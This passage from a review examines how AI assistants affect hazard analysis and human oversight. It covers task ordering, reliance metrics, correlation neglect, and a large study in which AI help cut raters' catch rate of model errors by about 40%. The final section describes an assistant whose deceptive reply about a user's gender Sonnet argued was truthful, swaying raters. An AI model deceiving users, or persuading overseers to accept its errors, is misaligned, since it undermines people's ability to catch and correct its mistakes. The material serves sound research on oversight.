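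A simpler calculation does not need the four factors. If the assistant finds 65% of the hazards, the analyst reviewing its draft has to find 57% of the rest for the pair to match the 85% she would find alone (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.85). If she spends most of her time checking the draft, she may well find fewer.

Other parts of the model have errors. Siddique derives a condition for AI-first work to do at least as well as the analyst alone:

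a ≥ h × (1 − s × t) ÷ (1 − s × t × h)

He reports the resulting threshold as 0.74, but his own numbers put it at 0.764 ÷ 0.914, or about 0.84. At 0.74, the AI-first formula gives only 76%, so a team that relied on the printed figure would approve an assistant that makes its analyses worse.

Siddique's comparison between AI-first work and merged analyses is also uneven, because it uses one analyst for AI-first work and three for merged analyses. Using three reviewers would raise the AI-first result from 68% to 73%, while using a single analyst would lower the merged result from 88% to 84%. By his formula, three analysts with no assistant already reach 88%, so almost all of the apparent gain over one analyst comes from the two extra people.

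The 84% is also too low. A merged list contains everything the analyst found, so unless the lead analyst throws something out, it can't fall below the 85% an analyst reaches alone. The formula underestimates the result because it adds the shared blind spots to the analyst's ordinary misses. For one analyst with no assistant, it gives 77.5% instead of 85%. If the blind spots are counted among what the analyst and the assistant already miss, the pair reaches about 87%.

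Only Siddique's AI-first formula includes time pressure. He defines human-first work with time compression in the analyst's initial phase, but leaves it out of the calculation. He also mentions, without using it, a factor of about 0.85 for merged analyses. The table below applies his formulas to one analyst and multiplies *h* by the same time factor in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | Full time | 85% of the time | 60% of the time |
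|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Independent analyses, merged | 88% (three analysts) | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| AI for clerical work only | 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Human first, AI second | 90% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

By these formulas, the analyst must keep about 92% of her original hours for human-first work with the assistant to match what she would achieve alone. If she keeps only 85% of her hours, the result falls below the 85% that an unhurried analyst reaches alone, and if she keeps 60%, it is no better than AI-first work. The AI-first results hardly change across the columns because the reviewer contributes so little to them.

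The ranking also depends on how capable the assistant is. If it finds 90% of the hazards instead of 65%, AI-first work reaches 91% even with the shortened schedule. Human-first work reaches 92% with full time but 84% when the time is cut to 85%. In Siddique's own formulas, a better assistant turns AI-first work from a loss of 17 points into a gain of 6, which contradicts his claim that whether the same tool helps or harms depends entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is.

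In this model, reviewing a draft from the assistant is risky when the assistant misses more hazards than the analyst would, and having the analyst work first is better only if managers leave the analyst enough time. Nobody yet knows which side of that threshold a current assistant falls on, because measuring *a* requires a complete list of hazards to score the assistant against.

### Trials that changed the order

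Medical researchers have tested the order directly, on tasks with reference answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI, an image classifier, put a red flag on any finding it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the image, and the other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output.

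Those who saw the AI's opinion from the start agreed with it slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, their accuracy was 96% when the AI was right, against 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 62%, against 66%. These differences are small, and the 66% has a standard error of 4 points. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90% respectively, and the AI alone scored 94%.

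The flags give a clearer sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees. Findings that the AI rated just above 60% were flagged and those just below were not, but the two groups should otherwise look much alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating at the start marked 20% of the findings just below the line as present and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who gave their own answer first marked 25% and 40%. For findings that need urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag. That is encouraging for safety work, although the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the main results.

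Answering first had a drawback too, because the radiologists then barely used the AI. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. Siddique reaches 90% by assuming that analysts accept 70% of the assistant's valid suggestions. The 5% and 70% rates are not directly comparable, since about half of the AI's flags were wrong and the radiologists were right to ignore those. But with an acceptance rate of 5%, his human-first formula gives 85.3%, hardly more than the analyst alone.

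*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with GPT-4 and 70 doctors. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on where the two disagreed. Sessions ran in December 2024 and January 2025. Each doctor worked for an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written it.

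| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis after their own | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second, so those doctors were compared with themselves.

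The 3-point advantage for AI-first work could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher, with an interval from 1.1% to 16%. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so this result needs replication. Still, someone who had learned from Siddique only that AI-first work is harmful would have expected the opposite.

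His formulas allow for it. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, and for *h* = 0.75 the threshold falls to 0.73, well below the AI's 0.87. With the trial's scores and Siddique's other assumptions, the formulas give 88% for AI first and 86% for human first, which matches the order of the observed 85% and 82%. This is only a rough check, because the trial graded diagnoses, while the formulas use the share of hazards found. It suggests that anchoring did little damage here because the doctors were anchoring on a source that was usually better than they were.

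The AI anchored on the doctors as well. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its analyses from each arm with the doctors' three initial diagnoses. The AI's list of five included all three in 3% of cases when it had not seen them and in 48% when it had, even though it had been instructed to work independently first. A list that repeated the doctor's three had room for only two new diagnoses. An analyst who pastes in her hazard list and asks for an independent opinion can expect something similar.

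Doctors who answered first could still be misled by bad advice. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The more recent *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that correct first answers rarely became wrong after doctors saw the AI's suggestions. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of answers with AI help and 37.2% without. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, which suggests that the doctors passed over many suggestions that would have improved their answers.

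Other evidence on order is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. That counts against a strict rule that people must finish their own assessment first. In *First Impressions* (2026), which studied shoppers rather than experts, an AI summary influenced people's opinions of a product more when they read it before user reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Opinions of a product have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether following the AI was a mistake.

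Hazard analysis differs from all these tasks because the analyst has to decide when to stop searching. A doctor with a written case fills a fixed number of spaces, and a radiologist works through 33 named findings. Scope framing and attention allocation account for most of the loss in Siddique's AI-first example. Both affect the open-ended search for hazards, which these trials barely tested. The trials provide good evidence that order affects agreement, but little about how many hazards an analyst would never think of after reading a draft.

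### Matching the order to the activity

Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity rather than for a whole project. It helps to ask whether the activity's main risk is an omission, and whether anyone has shown that the assistant does this particular task better than the analyst.

For open-ended searches, the safest order combines human-first work with independent analyses. The analyst writes and saves her list. Someone then gives the assistant the system description in a new conversation, without her list, and asks for its own. She compares and combines the two lists, then shows the assistant the result and asks what is missing. Keeping her list out of the assistant's first attempt should reduce the repetition that Everett and colleagues observed. In Siddique's formula, removing the assistant's anchoring raises the figure for human-first work from 90% to 92%, if the analyst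 has the full time.

This order also benefits from differences between people and models. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results because the two made different mistakes. If an assistant and an analyst miss the same hazards, merging their lists adds little, whatever the order. Qi and colleagues found that ChatGPT could give different answers when they repeated a question, so asking again in a new conversation may be worth the few minutes it takes.

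| Activity | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming losses and hazards | Analyst first, assistant separately, then merge | A hazard missing here takes its unsafe control actions and requirements with it |
| Drawing the control structure | Analyst draws, assistant compares the drawing with the design documents | In the one-way scheme, ChatGPT left the driver out of the braking system |
| Listing unsafe control actions | Analyst first, then the assistant with a strict template, then an open request for missing contexts | The template improves accuracy but yields fewer entries |
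| Finding causes | Analyst first, assistant separately, then a request for gaps | The list has no natural end, so a draft can easily set its limits |
| Rating severity | Analyst and assistant separately, then discuss differences | A rating seen in advance is an anchor, and a wrong one looks plausible |
| Formatting and cross-references | Assistant first, analyst checks | Errors are visible if the analyst keeps the original |

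The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no trial has compared these orders in a hazard analysis. The case for it is strongest in the rows where an omission would be hardest to notice later. The record also has to include the order used, because the finished analysis tables look the same whichever order produced them, and Siddique wants assessors to ask which one it was.

AI-first work is reasonable where the assistant has outperformed the analysts on comparable cases and a reviewer can check the result against something other than the draft. Looking up which clause of a standard applies to a requirement may qualify, but severity rating currently does not, because the models did so badly on the car cases in *SAFARI*. When a better model arrives, the team should test it on the activity in question, because it may now score above the threshold.

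In Siddique's formulas, human-first work loses its advantage when the analyst has only 60% of her usual time, and merging separate lists then fares best. The team can also limit the independent search to the areas where an omission would do the most harm, such as the commands that could kill someone, and accept a reviewed draft for the rest.

Clerical work needs a clear boundary. Suppose an analyst asks the assistant to remove duplicates from the water heater's list of causes, and the assistant merges "the controller keeps sending the signal" with "a sticking relay keeps the heater on". Both causes leave the water too hot, but a software fix for the controller won't fix the relay. In Siddique's formula, raising the probability of such boundary errors from 3% to 15% lowers quality from 84% to 79%. Analysts can guard against these errors by keeping the original list and having the assistant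 mark possible duplicates without deleting them.

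## Measuring whether an analyst relies on the assistant by the right amount

A team needs to know whether its analysts accept the assistant's correct suggestions and reject the wrong ones. Asking analysts how much they trust the assistant, or counting how many of their final answers are correct, isn't enough, because both results can look good while the analysts overlook most of the assistant's mistakes.

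### Trust scores and behaviour

People may give an assistant a poor rating and follow it anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and a fifth conversation tested how far people would follow it. Participants rated the assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed it in 61% of the final conversations. Some of this reliance was reasonable, because the assistant sometimes argued for the correct answer in the fifth conversation. But a team that saw only the rating would have expected much less reliance.

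Jones and colleagues also found that people adjusted to the assistant's record only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Hazard analysts mostly work without such feedback.

People's reliance can also change when their reported trust does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Reported trust did not change in either group, but people depended on the aid more as it improved and less as it got worse. This sensible adjustment would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

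Even a clear correlation between trust and reliance can mislead when it combines data from different groups. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, people who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.425), but the correlation was negative within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none. This can happen when the groups differ in both trust and agreement, so a company that pools questionnaires from several departments could draw the wrong conclusion about all of them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that trust, as measured by questionnaire, explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance among 223 dermatologists.

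Researchers often measure reliance by counting what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that none of these measures shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have.

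### One hundred cases

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether each of 100 commands could lead to a hazard. For each one, she writes down her answer, sees the assistant's, and then gives a final answer. Someone else knows the correct answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Analyst's first answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
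| Wrong | Right | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **72** | **72** |

Her overall accuracy is 72% both before and after she sees the assistant's answers, but her catch rate has halved. In the 20 cases where the assistant is wrong, she got 12 right on her own (60%) but only 6 after seeing its answers (30%). In the 80 cases where the assistant is right, her accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5%. These changes cancel out, so a manager who looks only at overall accuracy might conclude that the assistant made no difference.

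Shi and colleagues define both figures as conditional probabilities. If H = 1 means that the human is correct and A = 1 that the model is correct, then:

Catch rate: q₀ = P(H = 1 | A = 0)

Human accuracy when the model is right: q₁ = P(H = 1 | A = 1)

Overall accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the share of cases *p* that the model gets right:

Accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

The accuracy of the analyst's final answers is 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.72. If a new version of the assistant is right in 95% of cases, and q₀ and q₁ stay the same, her accuracy rises to 0.80, although she is no better at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

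The harm from a lower catch rate depends on what the mistakes are. Suppose the assistant in the table always answers "no hazard", so it is right about 80 harmless commands and wrong about 20 dangerous ones. With its help, the analyst clears six harmless commands she had wrongly suspected and dismisses six real hazards she had found. Her average accuracy stays the same, but the six hazards she dismissed remain in the finished system.

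Agreement and switching rates would not reveal the problem either. The analyst ends up agreeing with the assistant in 80 cases and changes her answer in 12. Both figures would be the same if all 12 changes had been improvements.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that the explanations helped people catch more errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

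A team has to use the same set of model errors with and without assistance to compare catch rates fairly, as Shi and colleagues did. A newer model may make fewer but subtler errors, so the catch rate can fall even if analysts check just as carefully.

The precision of a catch rate depends on how many errors the assistant makes in the test. An analyst who catches six errors out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 15% to 52%. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a team needs about 400 test cases to get 20 errors.

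### Switching to good advice and holding out against bad

The catch rate does not show whether the analyst missed an error from the start or had the right answer and gave it up. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities with two measures, both of which require the person to answer first without help.

*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to good advice. It is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. In the invented table this is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

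*Relative self-reliance* measures how often people who were right at first stay right when the AI gives them wrong advice. In the table, they do so in 6 out of 12 cases, or 50%.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This removes 68 of the 100 cases in the table, including the eight where the analyst and the assistant are both wrong. Those eight matter in a safety analysis because no disagreement prompts anyone to look again. The catch rate includes them, so teams should report it alongside the two measures.

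Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on about 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to good advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
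| Held out against bad advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust score, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting the words increased switching to good advice by 9 points, a borderline statistically significant result, while the trust score hardly changed. Across both groups, people who trusted the AI more switched to good advice more often and resisted bad advice less often.

People who saw only the AI's verdict changed their answer in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised, and hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. Their 71.9% rate of rejecting wrong advice is therefore weak evidence for Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that they could recognise it fairly well.

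A quick check is to add the two measures and subtract 100. Someone who ignores all advice or accepts all of it scores zero. The hotel groups score 1.5 without highlighting and 8.3 with it. The analyst in the invented table scores −20 because she is more likely to accept bad advice than good advice.

The same problem appears among professionals. The dermatologists each classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Küper and colleagues found 1,384 cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 139 of them (10.0%). In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched in 82 of them (14.4%).

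Overall accuracy still rose by about one point, because the doctors had more than twice as many chances to gain from the advice as to lose from it. The good and bad advice concerned different images, so these figures are not evidence that doctors preferred bad advice. Using a separate test, Küper and colleagues found stronger reliance on correct than on incorrect advice, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

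The same counts show whether a pair achieves complementarity. To beat the assistant, the analyst must reject bad advice in more cases than she rejects good advice. In the table she rejects bad advice in 6 cases and good advice in 14, so the pair's accuracy is 72%, below the assistant's 80%. To beat her unaided accuracy, she must accept good advice in more cases than she gives up a correct answer. Here both numbers are 6, so the pair only matches her unaided accuracy.

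Schemmer and colleagues give only the condition for beating the AI and treat it as sufficient for complementarity, but their own results show that it isn't. People who were shown only the AI's verdict scored 55.5% before seeing it and 53.9% afterward, so they beat the AI's 50% but did worse than they had on their own.

Schemmer and colleagues note that asking people for a first answer may itself reduce overreliance. A test that does this could therefore understate overreliance in a team whose analysts normally start from the assistant's draft. The team can instead give the same cases to comparable analysts without the assistant and use their answers as the baseline, but it then cannot tell which individuals changed their minds.

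### Counting the same evidence twice

These measures can show that an analyst relies on the assistant too much or too little, but not why. One possible reason is that she treats the assistant's evidence as new when it repeats what she already has. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences of this mistake in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*.

In their model, a person chooses between two answers that are equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each have some *cues*, pieces of evidence that favour the right answer on average but can mislead by chance. Each adds up their cues as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one answer is right, because independent evidence can be added on that scale. The person then adds some fraction of the AI's total to her own and picks the answer that the combined total favours.

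For someone who ignores the overlap between the two sets of cues, the probability of being right is Φ(r), where

r = (τH + βτA) / √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Φ | The standard normal distribution function, which turns r into a probability: Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84% |
| r | The strength of the combined evidence relative to its random variation |
| τH, τA | The capability of the human and of the AI, meaning how informative all their cues are together; with capability τ, either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)) |
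| λ | The overlap, from 0 (all of the AI's evidence is new to the person) to 1 (none of it is) |
| β | The weight the person puts on the AI's evidence: 1 takes it at face value, 0.5 counts half of it |

Kong and colleagues call β trust, but because it describes what people do with the evidence, it is closer to reliance as defined earlier.

The numerator is how far the evidence leans towards the right answer on average. The denominator is how much the evidence varies by chance, and the term 2βλτA is the extra variation from counting shared cues twice.

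Suppose that an analyst has read 20 equally informative facts about a water heater, which together give her a capability of 1. Working alone, she is right with probability Φ(√0.5), or 76.0%. The assistant has read only some of the same facts, so λ = 1 and it has nothing new to offer. If it has read five, its capability is 0.25, and an analyst who takes its evidence at face value gets

r = 1.25 / √(2 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.5)) = 0.668, and Φ(0.668) = 74.8%.

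| Facts the assistant has read | τA | β | Assistant alone | Analyst with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 63.8% | 75.6% |
| All 20 | 1 | 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

From the first row to the second, the assistant improves by five points but the analyst gets slightly worse. She now counts five facts twice and fifteen once, so if several of the five are misleading, they can outweigh the rest. Halving her trust reduces the damage but does not remove it. She would do best to give the assistant's evidence no weight, which would keep her at 76.0%.

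In the last row she counts all 20 facts twice. This does not change which answer comes out ahead, so her accuracy returns to 76.0%, but her confidence is too high. If the facts support odds of 3 to 1 for an answer, she will believe the odds are 9 to 1. An analyst who stops checking once she feels sure enough will therefore stop too early.

The harm in this example is at most about one percentage point. Overlap does more harm by limiting how much a good assistant can add. If the assistant is as capable as the analyst and she takes its evidence at face value, the pair reaches 84.1% accuracy when none of the evidence overlaps, 79.3% when half does and 76.0% when all of it does. With no overlap, trusting this assistant less lowers the pair's accuracy, from 84.1% to 82.9% if β is halved.

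An assistant can make a person who ignores overlap less accurate only if λ, the share of its evidence already familiar to the person, is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust (β = 1), that share must be more than half, and with β = 0.5, more than three quarters. The assistant must also be weak enough relative to the person. If λ = 0.9 and β = 1, it makes the person less accurate when its capability is below 80% of theirs.

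A sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with the person's help, and when trust is lower, it needs less of an advantage over the person to do so. With half the evidence shared, the AI overtakes the pair at 1.62 times the person's capability if trust (β) is 1, and at 1.41 times if β is 0.5.

### Agreement from a reader of the same documents

Suppose that, according to the heater's design document, the thermometer is at the outlet, but the installers put it inside the tank. The analyst reads the document and concludes that the controller will detect scalding water at the tap. She uploads the same document to the assistant, which agrees. Both conclusions rest on the same incorrect sentence, so the assistant's agreement suggests that she read the document correctly but is almost no evidence that the thermometer is at the outlet. A photograph of the tank would be better evidence of the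 thermometer's location.

A larger assistant does not necessarily solve the problem. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI draws its cues at random from all the evidence on a question, a person should expect to know the same share of those cues as of the evidence as a whole, however many cues the AI draws. An analyst who has read 80% of the relevant material would then expect to know about 80% of what the assistant relies on. In practice, AI systems do not draw their evidence at random, and Kong and colleagues suggest training them to supply what people lack. An analyst can do something similar by giving the assistant material she has not read, such as maintenance logs or incident reports from similar heaters, and asking which source supports each point.

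A disagreement between the analyst and the assistant is more informative when both have read the same documents. In that case, at least one of them has misread something or is relying on other knowledge, and the analyst can look for the passage on which they disagree.

### People working with GPT-4o and Llama

Kong and colleagues tested their account on ChatBench, a public dataset of crowd workers answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they used, each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

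Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The two conditional measures in the table below come from counts that Kong and colleagues published.

| | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and AI together | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker's accuracy when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 38% | 33% |
| Worker's accuracy when the AI was right | 91% | 92% |
| Overlap (λ) | 0.07 | 0.13 |

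GPT-4o alone scored about three points higher than workers using it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between Llama alone and workers using Llama was too small to tell which was better. Workers did far better with either model than without one, so neither result is a reason to reject AI help. But workers using GPT-4o lost more by rejecting its correct answers (89 cases) than they gained by correcting its wrong ones (51 cases).

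Workers treated the two models almost identically. The GPT-4o pairs scored 5.6 points higher mainly because GPT-4o was right more often, not because the workers were better at catching errors. A company that replaced Llama with GPT-4o and tracked only average accuracy could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285 from the workers' answers, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of its ideal weight. They still followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. The weight applies to log-odds, and the AI's were often extreme. Evidence worth 199 to 1, for example, still counts for about 4.5 to 1 after the discount.

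The ideal weight is also a demanding standard because it depends on information the workers didn't have. Kong and colleagues calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often the model got each question right across up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one response. Some of what looks like too little trust may be a reasonable reaction to not knowing how reliable the AI was on that question.

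To see what better-calibrated trust could achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this was because the workers, unlike the rule, could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. General advice to trust AI more would therefore have helped workers using GPT-4o but might have harmed the accuracy of those using Llama.

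ChatBench does not show the harmful double-counting seen in the water heater example. With β at 0.285, overlap would have to exceed 0.86 for the AI to make workers less accurate, and the estimates of overlap are far below that. These estimates are rough, though, and a second method gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing the order of the two models.

Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in maths to roughly zero in moral reasoning. It could be much higher in hazard analysis, where the analyst and the assistant often work from the same design documents.

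The data also contradict the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. Kong and colleagues could not determine how well workers allowed for overlap, because one method estimated their awareness of it at about a third of full awareness and another estimated it at full awareness. The formula for someone who ignores overlap therefore describes an extreme case.

### Limits of the model

The model has only two possible answers but the ChatBench questions had four, so Kong and colleagues treated every answer as either right or wrong. With their estimates of capability, the formula for an AI working alone gives an accuracy of 84% for GPT-4o and 82% for Llama, but the observed figures were 88.4% and 78.7%. Kong and colleagues used the observed figures to compare the pairs with the AI alone, so ChatBench supports the general account better than it supports the exact formula.

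The model also assumes that the person knows how capable she and the AI are. In ChatBench, researchers could estimate both abilities from an answer key. A safety team rarely has an answer key for a new system, and an assistant's record on general knowledge questions is a poor guide to how well it will judge the commands in a chemical plant. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to high-stakes work, where a mistaken recommendation to automate could cause harm.

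The model fits hazard analysis least well when the analyst is searching for hazards. The formula applies once someone has asked whether a particular command is dangerous. Neither the formula nor the measures of switching and holding out account for commands that nobody thought to ask about. To calculate a catch rate for omissions, a team would need the number of hazards missing from the assistant's list, which it has to estimate by other means, such as planting known hazards in a test case.

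## What happens when people check AI outputs with AI help

A team with an answer key can count how many of a model's errors people catch. In the largest such count so far, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 safety-relevant items from 416 people checking AI systems. Some raters worked alone and others had help from a language model. The help changed their overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, but it cut the share of errors they caught by about 40%.

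### The tasks and the two kinds of help

The items come from eight datasets and resemble the work of overseeing AI. In one dataset, the rater decides whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse. In another, the rater judges whether the assistant's final message in a conversation is deceptive. In others, the rater judges whether an agent's record of its actions looks suspicious, or which of two replies a user preferred. The largest dataset tests knowledge of different cultures.

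Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. This was reasonable, because nobody can improve much on a model that is nearly always right. But the models probably made more errors in this study than they would in much everyday use.

Three raters answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In the first kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. Raters saw the answers in random order and were not told how confident Sonnet was. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether people would recognise the right answer when Sonnet preferred a wrong one.

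In the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers. The aim was to direct human effort to where the model was unsure.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
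| Catch rate without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Catch rate with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Raters working alone got roughly 500 of these right, while raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got roughly 280 right. The raters who saw Sonnet's answers made up most of this loss on the items Sonnet got right, so the average hardly changed.

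Gemini's subtasks were a small improvement if the rater's answer is final and all mistakes are equally serious. But people check an AI system to catch its mistakes, and both kinds of help made them do worse on the cases the AI got wrong.

### Unsafe plans and deceptive messages

In the robot tasks, raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They let through about one unsafe plan in ten when they worked alone, and nearly one in five when Sonnet gave them candidate answers. With help, they were also more accurate on safe plans, so they had become more willing to let the robot proceed.

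Sonnet also accepted more unsafe tasks than unaided people did. On robot tasks that named the objects and actions explicitly, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, so a few unusually careful raters could account for part of the difference.

Offering people several answers to choose from did little to correct Sonnet's mistakes. When its favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on users' preferences, which is worse than choosing at random. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so its arguments probably conveyed its preference.

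In one deception item, a user asks which statement about eating disorders fits "my demographic trend", and the assistant picks "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. The user then asks what the assistant knows about their gender, and it replies that it has no such information. All three raters working without AI help called this deceptive. Sonnet preferred the argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who read that argument agreed with it, although the correct reading was also on their screen.

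Gemini often left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. Splitting a question into subtasks could also hide a correct answer from raters. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but its subtasks did not show that answer, and three raters who followed them each chose a different wrong director.

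The effect of AI help on accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when institutions should treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, probably in part because the assistant could not search the web.

### Perfect selection and the attempts to reach it

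Unaided raters and Sonnet were about equally accurate, but on different items. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore add 12.7 points to Sonnet's 65.3% accuracy and reach 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with a second model instead of people would add less. On the test items, perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini gives 74.9%, compared with 78.1% for Gemini and people and 79.1% for Sonnet and people.

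Assistance lowers the ceiling for perfect selection to about 72%, because aided raters correct only 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, or about 7% of all items.

In a real system, there is no way to know which source is right, so Shi and colleagues tried rules that choose a source by confidence, a method called routing. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

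Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a signal. It was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sonnet also sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe robot tasks, this led a rule based on the model's consistency to discard 39 human corrections.

On the robot and deception datasets, three routers all missed about 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3% or 4%. A safety team that reviews only the entries its assistant is unsure about could miss the most serious errors in the same way.

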